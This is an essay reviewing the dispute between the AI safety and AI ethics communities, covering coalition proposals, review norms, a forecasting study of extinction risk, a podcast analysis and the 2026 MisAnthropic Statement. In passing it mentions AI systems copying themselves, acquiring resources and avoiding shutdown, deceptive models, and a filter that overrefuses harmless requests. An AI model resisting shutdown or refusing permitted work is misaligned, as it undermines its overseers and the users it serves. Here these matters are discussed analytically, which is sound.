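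One example from Stix and Maas is tools that let companies or governments steer what people see and believe. Ethicists object to the surveillance and manipulation that these tools already make possible. Longtermists fear that one generation could use them to impose its values on all later ones. Both groups could support the same law against these tools. Stix and Maas expect similar agreement on disinformation, military AI and how carefully researchers should publish work that others could misuse.

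Stix and Maas think officials will treat a divided field as a set of competing interest groups, and they cite cases from other technologies. In 2003 a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced nanotechnology to a caricature, and Stix and Maas believe researchers in the field missed a chance to influence policy. The scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s were more successful. They agreed on concrete goals, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting the missiles.

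A few chosen cases can't show that unity brings success. The missile scientists are also an odd precedent for this proposal, because they shared a theory of nuclear deterrence as well as a policy, while Stix and Maas want the AI communities to agree on policy without sharing reasons.

Stix and Maas themselves discuss three drawbacks. Suppose both communities support a law that requires outside tests of every large AI model before its release. If the regulator can afford only ten tests, ethicists will want to use most of them to look for discrimination, and safety researchers to look for loss of control. The agreement can then break down because nobody worked out in advance how far it went. It may also come too early, since both sides might have come to prefer a different law if they had kept talking.

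The third danger is that the two sides agree only on a phrase, such as "responsible AI development". Stix and Maas call this the worst of both worlds, since it hides the disagreement and produces no action. They want every agreement to name a concrete policy, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests.

People who sign such an agreement don't need to judge each other's motives, because a supporter's bad ideology doesn't make a good law worse. They can still attack that ideology elsewhere. The method is less useful for research collaboration. Campaigners can back the same law for incompatible reasons, but a research paper consists largely of reasoning, and its co-authors have to agree on most of it.

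### Four ways of handling the dispute

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish their four modes of engagement by how directly researchers face the tensions between the fields and whether they move the fields closer together or further apart.

In radical confrontation, researchers mainly try to discredit the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the examples of attributing malign intent to the founders of AI safety and dismissing AI ethics as untechnical or too minor to matter for humanity's future. They accept careful confrontation, which can show whose evidence a field accepts, who gets to do "serious" work and which problems funders consider worthwhile, but object to attacks with little scholarship behind them, such as hasty blog posts and social media exchanges. They think these attacks put off newcomers and crowd out people with mixed or uncertain views.

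Disengagement can look more professional. A researcher who disengages avoids comparing the two agendas, answers awkward questions by suggesting that everyone get on with the technical work, or treats the dispute as a clash of personalities. This avoids conflict but leaves stereotypes in place, for example that all safety researchers are committed longtermists or that AI ethics is only about algorithmic fairness.

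In compartmentalised coexistence, AI safety and AI ethics researchers attend the same conference but speak on separate panels, or divide a project so that one group handles fairness and the other alignment. Problems that involve both can then go unnoticed. Each group may also mention the other's concerns for show without changing its own work.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, in which researchers identify what they can't agree on and work together where they can. They might hold structured debates, define a problem that has both safety and ethical aspects, or design tests of AI systems together. "Bridging" can mean connecting the communities, their worldviews or the problems they study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defend only the last, saying the others would need sociological and anthropological research they had not done.

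Critical bridging requires people to face their points of friction, whereas Stix and Maas want them to bypass their theoretical disagreements. The choice between the two approaches probably depends on the deadline. A coalition with a month to comment on a bill doesn't have time to settle the moral status of future generations first, but two people who plan to spend three years on a research project should find out early where they disagree.

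### Five recommendations for individuals and institutions

Bristow and colleagues worry about what political scientists call ideological sorting, in which people's opinions on separate questions line up until two opposed groups remain. Members of each group then find it easier to stereotype the other, and people with a mixture of views are no longer heard. Bristow and colleagues intend the recommendations to prevent this, and they think the same lessons apply to disputes with accelerationists.

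They first suggest that institutions cover the whole range of concerns by assigning them to different teams. A government could do this without deciding which danger matters most. But this is close to the division of labour that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh criticise, so someone would have to be responsible for problems that don't belong to any one team.

Their next two recommendations are to bring people from many backgrounds into joint projects and to test disputed claims empirically where possible. Researchers have begun to test the distraction claim. The fifth is to use democratic processes, such as public assemblies on how AI should behave, so that neither community decides alone. An assembly could settle what the public wants from AI companies, but not whether an advanced system would resist being shut down.

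The fourth recommendation from Bristow and colleagues deals most directly with how individuals argue. It asks people to act as "surprising validators", who say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. An ethicist might acknowledge that some recent advances in AI are real, while a safety researcher might criticise colleagues who belittle harms short of extinction. People often keep such opinions to themselves because they wrongly believe that nobody else in their group shares them, so one person speaking up may make it easier for others to do the same.

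Conceding points to the other side can be risky for a doctoral student whose supervisor and funder are both on the student's own side, so it is more reasonable to expect it of people with permanent jobs. People who make concessions can also unintentionally harm their whole community if outsiders quote them to discredit it, so they need to say exactly what they concede.

Bristow and colleagues also advise on how to criticize ideology, building on their distinction between the general concept of AI safety and particular conceptions of it. Good and bad ideas are often mixed together, and a field with objectionable origins can develop in a valuable direction, so a critic should identify which parts of a research agenda depend on the objectionable idea. If a calculation of risk assigns enormous value to future digital people, the critic can attack that calculation without condemning a colleague's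 method for detecting deception in a model. Bristow and colleagues also want critics to acknowledge good faith where it exists and to give people a way to correct what was wrong with their work.

The proposals have different consequences for pathologising. In the table, the first two rows apply advice about cooperation to arguments about motives.

| Proposal | Claims a follower would avoid | Criticism a follower could still make |
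|---|---|---|
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh | The other community's subject has no bearing on ours | Almost anything, including attacks on motives |
| Stix and Maas | A policy we support is tainted by our partners' reasons for it | Any criticism that doesn't undermine the shared policy |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | The other field's founders are malign, or its problems are trivial | Well-researched criticism of power, status and funding |
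| Bristow and colleagues | Bad origins discredit a whole research agenda | Criticism of particular ideas, conflicts of interest and benefits to companies |

### Rules that someone enforces

Conferences have codes of conduct with penalties, although the organisers did not write them to settle this dispute. In its *Community Agreements* for 2026, FAccT asks attendees to report even minor violations, but says that most will bring no penalty unless they form a pattern or escalate. According to FAccT, a panel of at least three people reviewed every complaint at the 2024 conference and could dismiss someone from the event.

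The panel was to follow the policies of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. ACM's harassment policy, which SIGIR's *Conference Code of Conduct* reproduces in part, covers ACM events and messages sent through its own channels, including social media. ACM directs complaints about papers to its code of ethics or its plagiarism policy instead.

Suppose a speaker at FAccT calls an audience member a eugenicist for once accepting a grant from an effective altruist foundation. The audience member could complain, and a panel would decide whether the remark broke the rules. If the speaker made the accusation in a paper, the complaint would have to go through a different procedure. The harassment policy probably wouldn't apply at all to a personal blog or a podcast, where much of the quarrel between the communities has taken place.

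Some rules for peer reviewers come closer to a standard for disagreement. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) publishes position papers, which argue for a view about what the field should do. Its 2025 call for position papers told reviewers to judge mainly whether the position was compelling and deserved more exposure, whether or not they agreed with it. Under this rule, a safety researcher can't reject a paper just because it describes talk of extinction as a distraction. But a reviewer who thinks only a deluded person could hold a view is unlikely to find it compelling. ICML again had separate criteria for position papers in 2026, so such rules don't cover ordinary research papers.

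In 2025, ICML's review form also required reviewers to affirm that they were following the conference's code of conduct. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for natural language research conferences, has a more practical arrangement. Since October 2024, it has let authors report common faults in reviews, such as rudeness or a claim that the work isn't new without references to support it. The area chair judges each report and takes it into account when summing up the reviews. The list of faults could easily include attacking the author's affiliation instead of the paper.

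Funders seem to have nothing similar. The assurance that one funder gave Cremer and Kemp was only a forum comment, and a future applicant could not rely on it.

### Two criticisms restated

A published criticism from each side can show what a rule against pathologising would change. As TIME reports their argument, Gebru and Torres say that the TESCREAL ideologies have links to eugenics and also predispose followers to accept almost any means, even widespread poverty, if these make the safe creation of AI slightly more likely. The history and the moral reasoning are open to inspection. The diagnosis is that people who hold these views have acquired a disposition to tolerate cruelty. Without it, the criticism might read:

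Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, led the British Eugenics Society, and some founders of AI safety took part in later transhumanist movements. Some longtermists argue that reducing the risk of extinction by a tiny amount can matter more than relieving poverty today. Anyone who relies on that argument should say which harms to living people they would refuse to accept.

This version is still uncomfortable for longtermists, but it no longer applies to a safety researcher who has never used the argument and fears for people already alive. Gebru and Torres could restore the claim about dispositions if they had evidence for it. A psychologist could gather that evidence by asking longtermists, and similar people who reject longtermism, how much present harm they would accept for a given reduction in risk. Without it, critics can show what the theory permits, but not what its believers would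 do.

The criticism from the safety side is Häggström's suggestion that ethicists' politics lead them to accept weak evidence against existential risk. Behind this is a complaint about their arguments, which he could make on its own:

Some AI ethicists dismiss existential risk without saying where the case for it fails. That case assumes that machines could become far better than people at whatever is needed to take control, that this could happen fairly soon, and that such machines might pursue goals that harm people unless developers prevent it. Critics should say which assumption they reject and why.

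An ethicist could reject the first assumption by arguing that only living things can be intelligent, or the last by arguing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would understand that killing people is wrong. Häggström replies to the first objection that evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, and he sees no reason why engineers couldn't match it. He thinks the second confuses facts with values, since a machine could know what people consider wrong without caring about it. These replies may not persuade the ethicist, but the two would be arguing about machines again.

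Restating a criticism can also expose its weak points. Häggström originally claimed that ethicists "rarely" explain themselves. Given the objections already in print, it is easier to defend the claim that "some" ethicists don't.

Other critics have made serious charges without ever speculating about safety researchers' motives. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued that the technical agenda of AI safety could not answer critical questions about advanced AI. They pointed out that companies were reportedly investing heavily in this agenda while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

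Häggström does the same when he answers the charge that existential risk is science fiction. He says people in 1920 would have thought a moon landing in 1969 was science fiction too. His example shows that a scenario can sound like fiction and still happen, though it doesn't make this one likely.

### Objections to bridging and civility

Civility rules can protect the side with more money. Suppose both communities promise to stop using hostile language. A safety organisation with a large grant from Coefficient Giving can continue its work. An ethics institute with a small budget may depend on sharp public criticism to get attention, and the funding of AI safety is one of its targets. If the people who enforce the rule depend on the same donors as the safety organisation, they may be more likely to object to that criticism than to a polite refusal to fund the institute.

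A general duty to assume good faith would give executives with a financial interest trust they haven't earned. An appeal for unity by the ethicist Wendell Wallach illustrates the problem. In Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023), he warns against a "witch-hunt among would-be allies". He accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of releasing ChatGPT although they knew it violated UNESCO's principles for ethical AI. Yet he also says that the companies' leaders, like everyone who raises concerns about AI, are people of good intent. That is a claim about motives, just as an accusation of greed would be, and he gives little evidence for it.

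Wallach's own example favours a rule against pathologising critics over a rule about tone. In 2023 the US senator Chris Murphy warned on Twitter that "something is coming" and that the country wasn't ready. AI researchers replied that he had misunderstood the technology and was hyping it. Murphy accused one of them of trying to stop people like him from joining the conversation. A rule about tone might have restrained the researchers, who were disputing a powerful politician's facts, while a rule against pathologising would have required Murphy to answer their criticism before guessing at the reason for it.

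Some people object to any limit on discussing motives. An essay on Schneier on Security (2023) argues that the public must recognise the ideologies behind what it hears about AI, and suggests looking for them in the words each camp uses. This is a good way to find questions, such as whether a company that promises "safety" means safety from discrimination too. But vocabulary is poor evidence about an individual, since about half of the authors in Roytburg and Miller's network used terms from both fields. The rule also needn't prevent anyone from tracing funding, or from discussing motives when they have to take a speaker's word for something.

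A deeper objection is that some views are too misguided to justify working with the people who hold them. In Emily Bender's view, excerpted by OODA Loop, fantasies inspire safety researchers' fears. Someone who agrees has no more reason to seek common ground with those researchers than a doctor has with a faith healer. Working with them could even do harm by making the fantasies look respectable and helping companies sell them. A safety researcher can similarly argue that if AI may kill everyone within years, an ally who publicly calls that idea absurd will weaken any joint demand for action.

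This is a good reason to let people refuse to collaborate, but a rule about how to argue can still apply to those who refuse. Bender can decline to write with a safety researcher and still state the researcher's argument accurately and say what is wrong with it. A refusal is also easier to justify when it rests on what the person has said or done. Someone might refuse to work with Bostrom because of his email about race and intelligence, but the email isn't a reason to refuse a student who cites his book.

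Calls for unity can also hide real conflicts of value. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, studied a related problem in AI development. When people who label training data disagree about whether a message is hateful, developers often keep only the majority's answer, which may discard the judgement of those who know the language best. Fazelpour and Fleisher mention models that wrongly labelled posts in African American English as toxic. They argue that suppressing relevant disagreement makes a system less accurate and less fair to marginalised groups.

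The same could happen when people draft a joint statement. If eight safety researchers and two ethicists vote on each sentence, the ethicists' objections will disappear, and readers will think everyone agreed. Coalition members may also stop saying things their allies would find strange or offensive, even if they are true. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that they may underestimate the value of radical confrontation where compromise would weaken regulation or let companies use the language of ethics or safety as cover.

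Fazelpour and Fleisher want people to record disagreements and the reasons on each side, though they don't think all disagreement is useful. A joint statement could do this by listing where its signatories disagree. This list would make the statement less impressive to a minister, but would also make it harder for the minister to claim that both communities support something only one of them wanted.

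### Which rules survive

These objections show that there is no general duty to be polite, assume good intentions or collaborate. There is still a narrower duty to answer an argument before explaining why someone believes it. A poor institute can meet this duty as easily as a rich one, and either can criticise donors by name without breaching it. Both restated criticisms are consistent with it, though neither is gentle.

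The advice to judge people by their own words and actions, not by their associates, is sound for a similar reason. It still holds people responsible for what they have done, but it doesn't make a student at a reading group answer for a billionaire. Stix and Maas's method is defensible if the parties name a specific policy, publish their remaining disagreements and set a date to review the agreement. Without these conditions, critics could say it creates false unity.

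Surprising validation works best if both sides concede something. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethicists want safety researchers to admit that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. In return, ethicists could admit that the risk may be real even though companies benefit from talking about it. Both sides could make these admissions without changing their estimates of the danger.

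These standards are easiest to enforce in reviewing. A funder could require reviewers to tie each objection to a passage in the proposal, and let applicants report reviews that speculate about their beliefs or friends. This would catch a reviewer who writes that the applicant belongs to a cult, but not one who thinks so and complains about the sample size instead.

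## What happened when the two sides worked together

A few people have tried to work through the disagreement together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI threatens humanity's survival. The project ran in April and May 2023, soon after the letter calling for a pause. It was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

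### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

In a forecasting tournament the year before, AI experts had thought extinction was much more likely than "superforecasters" did. Superforecasters are generalists with an unusually good record of predicting events. Neither group persuaded the other, and some readers suspected that many participants were new to the arguments and hadn't had enough time to absorb them.

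The new project therefore lasted eight weeks. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had 11 experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Everyone read background material, argued online and joined video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

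They all estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
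| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median estimate fell by five points, but little of the drop was due to the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

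The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that should be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations, so such a finding would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without these abilities appearing. On average, though, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

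Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how a good crux could change one person's estimate. A sceptic who starts at 1% might give some event a 20% chance, then raise their estimate to about 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. Even the higher figure would be far below the concerned group's 25%. At least half the participants in each group found a question that was roughly as informative as this one, or more so.

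The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. The economic effects of AI mattered little to either. But each group said it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people they trust would change their minds only in response to surprising new evidence, although some participants may simply follow their friends.

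The two groups based their estimates on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected people to be in a similar position once machines were much more intelligent than they were. Yet many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

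The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for. It would be a good reason to ask the same 22 people for new estimates, though it doesn't settle the METR question, which depends on what testers find.

### How far the result applies to ethicists

The sceptics weren't chosen to represent AI ethics, and most were generalists. They shared many ethicists' low estimate of the danger, but superforecasters have no careers in AI ethics to defend and haven't spent years being told that discrimination is a "pet issue". The participants also didn't have to decide who should get a grant or whether bias deserved more attention than extinction. The study therefore covers only the part of the dispute about the odds of disaster, among people with less reason to resent each other.

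The source of the funding would also have been a problem. An ethicist might well have refused to join a project funded by Open Philanthropy, whose staff had helped choose the opposing participants. A version for the two communities would need either a funder that both accept or one from each side, and each community would have to nominate its own participants.

The study does show that an ethicist's low estimate of the risk is not in itself a sign of the ignorance, habit or ideology that Häggström suspects. The sceptics worked on the question for a median of 80 hours, understood the case for worrying, and still put the risk at 0.12%. A high estimate is not such a sign either, since the concerned group listened to good objections for eight weeks and still put the risk at 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open the possibility that motives influenced people's beliefs, but they don't attribute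 such motives to only one side.

### Disagreements on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), a revised version of a study first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong compared opponents without getting them to meet. They used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many with scientists and technologists. The episodes ran from April 2018 to March 2026 and contained 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects.

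For each conclusion, the models listed the speaker's premises, including unstated ones, and sorted them into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and value judgements. They then paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and looked for premises that contradicted each other. If resolving one contradiction would also resolve another, the models counted only the first as a root of the disagreement.

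The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects machines to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures. Yampolskiy thinks that systems that rewrite themselves can't be permanently controlled, and that humanity won't get a second chance.

Across disagreeing pairs on existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect and 26% were about forecasts. Only 11% were about value judgements, fewer than expected given how often the speakers made such judgements. On jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts and 7% were about values. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where people can accept that a chatbot reduces loneliness and still deny that it offers real friendship. But that comparison rested on only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions,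 and the excess of value disagreements was not statistically significant.

The method can evidently detect moral disagreements between speakers. People often don't mention their values, so Koçak and colleagues also had the models infer them. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

However, the sample could hardly have revealed the main moral difference between AI safety and AI ethics. Both communities oppose extinction, but they disagree about how much weight a small chance of it deserves compared with present injustice. To find that disagreement, the researchers would have had to compare what one guest said about extinction with what another said about discrimination, but they only compared guests on the same topic. They also chose topics with plenty of speakers on both sides, unlike most of the podcast's other topics about AI and society.

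Sorting people into optimists and pessimists about existential risk would also put an ethicist who thinks extinction is a fantasy in the same group as an executive who thinks AI will make everyone rich. The disagreement between Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio over jobs is closer to the dispute between the communities. They agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but differ over whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent action to help those it harms.

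In their defence, Koçak and colleagues point out that the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration also traced disagreement to forecasts and causes, even though its eight weeks gave participants time to reveal unstated values. But the institute asked participants for probabilities, so it would have missed much of the same moral disagreement.

A better test would ask people from both communities to assume a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and then divide $100 million between preventing it and reducing discrimination. If safety researchers gave $80 million to preventing extinction and ethicists gave $30 million, the difference couldn't come from their estimates of how likely extinction is. It might still come from different views about what the money could achieve, so the test would have to specify that as well.

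### A conference for both communities

Roytburg and Miller presented their network study at the 2026 meeting of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They praise the association for combining safety, ethics and alignment in its mission, but note that its call for papers still tends to put these subjects in separate tracks.

Separate tracks help organisers find reviewers who know the methods, but they can undo much of the benefit of a joint conference. Ethicists could be the only people who review a paper on biased lending and hear it presented, while only safety researchers do so for a paper on deceptive AI. Mixed tracks alone wouldn't fix the imbalance in money and presence that one attendee complained about.

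Roytburg and Miller want the conference to hold joint tracks, workshops and meetings for doctoral students, with reviewers from both fields. Some would accept only papers that technical and social scientists wrote together.

Mixed panels would need a rule about what reviewers may object to. Suppose a conference accepts papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10, and two safety reviewers would each give a paper on deceptive AI an 8. If the organisers replace one of them with an ethicist who thinks the subject is a fantasy and gives the paper a 3, the average falls to 5.5 and the paper is rejected. The same could happen to a paper on discrimination. A chair who discounted objections to the topic but kept those about evidence would prevent this. Mixed panels would also give researchers scores from both sides for the same paper, which they need to find out how common such hostility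 is.

The authorship rule would bring together technical and social scientists, but not necessarily safety and ethics researchers. Many ethicists are computer scientists, and one of them could satisfy the rule by writing about fairness with a sociologist who studies it, without either having met a safety researcher. The rule would also be hardest on newcomers, who don't know anyone in the other discipline, and might tempt others to add a colleague's name to a finished paper. Doctoral meetings seem the best place to try it, since organisers could introduce students to each other first.

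Roytburg and Miller also suggest shared tests, such as one that requires a model to both resist jailbreaking and treat different groups equally. Such a test could expose conflicts between the two goals. A filter that refuses every suspicious request might resist jailbreaking very well but refuse harmless questions more often when people write them in African American English. Researchers who tested only for jailbreaking would miss this problem.

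### The statement on superintelligence

Signing a joint statement requires much less of people than writing a joint paper. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it.

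The second condition gives the public the kind of say the DAIR authors demanded in 2023. But the statement treats superintelligence as a real prospect. An ethicist who regards it as hype would lose nothing from a ban, but signing would help make the hype respectable. The statement also contains nothing about harm from existing systems.

The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 came closer to ethicists' concerns, warning about companies replacing people in more and more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Safety campaigners have practical reasons for broadening their demands. In a poll that Transformer cites, extinction came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the publication that AI safety needs allies with their own constituencies. Leicht fears that a broader campaign would drop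 existential risk, the reverse of the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, at least 80 prominent people accused the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement* of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They concluded that it was "not a safe AI company".

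About 20 of the people on the first day's list work for AI safety groups, research AI safety or campaign for a pause. They include Dan Hendrycks, Max Tegmark, Nate Soares and John Sherman, who signed despite having parted with the Center for AI Safety. Signatories from AI ethics include Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine learning ethics team until Musk's cuts, and Émile Torres, listed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist". The head of the Authors Guild and the director of Tech Justice Law also signed. Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Buolamwini are not on the list.

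Torres's signature is the most informative because Torres's TESCREAL argument held that people who want to slow AI down share their roots with those who want to speed it up. Torres nevertheless signed alongside both, including the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon of Extropic. Someone can evidently believe the argument and still cooperate with the people it describes, provided the aim is narrow enough.

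The wording made it easier for the two sides to work together. The signatories rejected Anthropic's attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good". A critic of longtermism can read that as an attack on utilitarian calculation, while a safety researcher can read it as a warning about one company's overconfidence. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes a sentence about the need to "curb Anthropic's political influence" that is not in the published text and may come from an earlier draft.

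The signatories agreed on an opponent but not on a policy. Stix and Maas wanted agreements to name a concrete measure, and this one doesn't. The coalition would probably split over any bill, because Verdon wants AI built as fast as possible, while Holly Elmore of PauseAI US wants development to stop. In Constantin (2026), *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Hendrycks described its members as people who "disagree on almost everything".

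Some of the charges are easy to check. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, says that in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The charge that the company's lobbying is "self-serving" needs more evidence, because it is about motives. The statement also leaves out facts in Anthropic's favour. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) mentions that the company was fighting the White House in court over restrictions on military use of its models, and Amodei had publicly asked for limits on the whole industry.

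Who organised the statement is not entirely clear. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety did, but the center wrote in its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it "joined" the coalition. The contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the center. An ethicist deciding whether to sign would care whether they were joining a coalition of equals or lending their name to a safety group's campaign.

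Concerns about money and access may have kept some safety researchers from signing. No one on the first day's list gave their affiliation as METR or Apollo Research, which both test AI companies' models. Their staff may have feared losing access to Anthropic, but they may also have disagreed with the text or never seen it. Geoffrey Irving publicly criticised Anthropic by signing, even though Resolution, the organisation he leads, depends heavily on money from Moskovitz, an early investor in the company.

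### Whether cooperation lasted

The statement was easy to sign partly because signatories kept their own jobs and funders and didn't have to share a budget. Each signature also counted equally, whether it came from a professor or the head of a rich institute. A joint research project is harder because someone has to pay for it, choose the question and decide whose methods count. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups were the same size, but the funder was much closer to one of them. The participants still understood each other, perhaps because they had a single question to answer and no money to divide.

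The adversarial collaboration was not designed to make opponents co-authors. The institute's researchers wrote the report and quoted participants anonymously, which makes it easier for participants to admit doubts but gives them no publication credit. Institute researchers also wrote a later version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The MisAnthropic Statement is less than three weeks old, so it is too early to expect a joint grant or paper from it.

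IASEAI's meetings are more likely to lead to lasting collaborations, and their organisers could check whether they have. They could list pairs of attendees from different communities who had never published together, and count how many did so within three years of the meeting. Since people who go to such a meeting are already open to the other side, the organisers should compare them with people who registered but couldn't come. They could also ask both groups about joint grant applications and job offers, including the unsuccessful ones.
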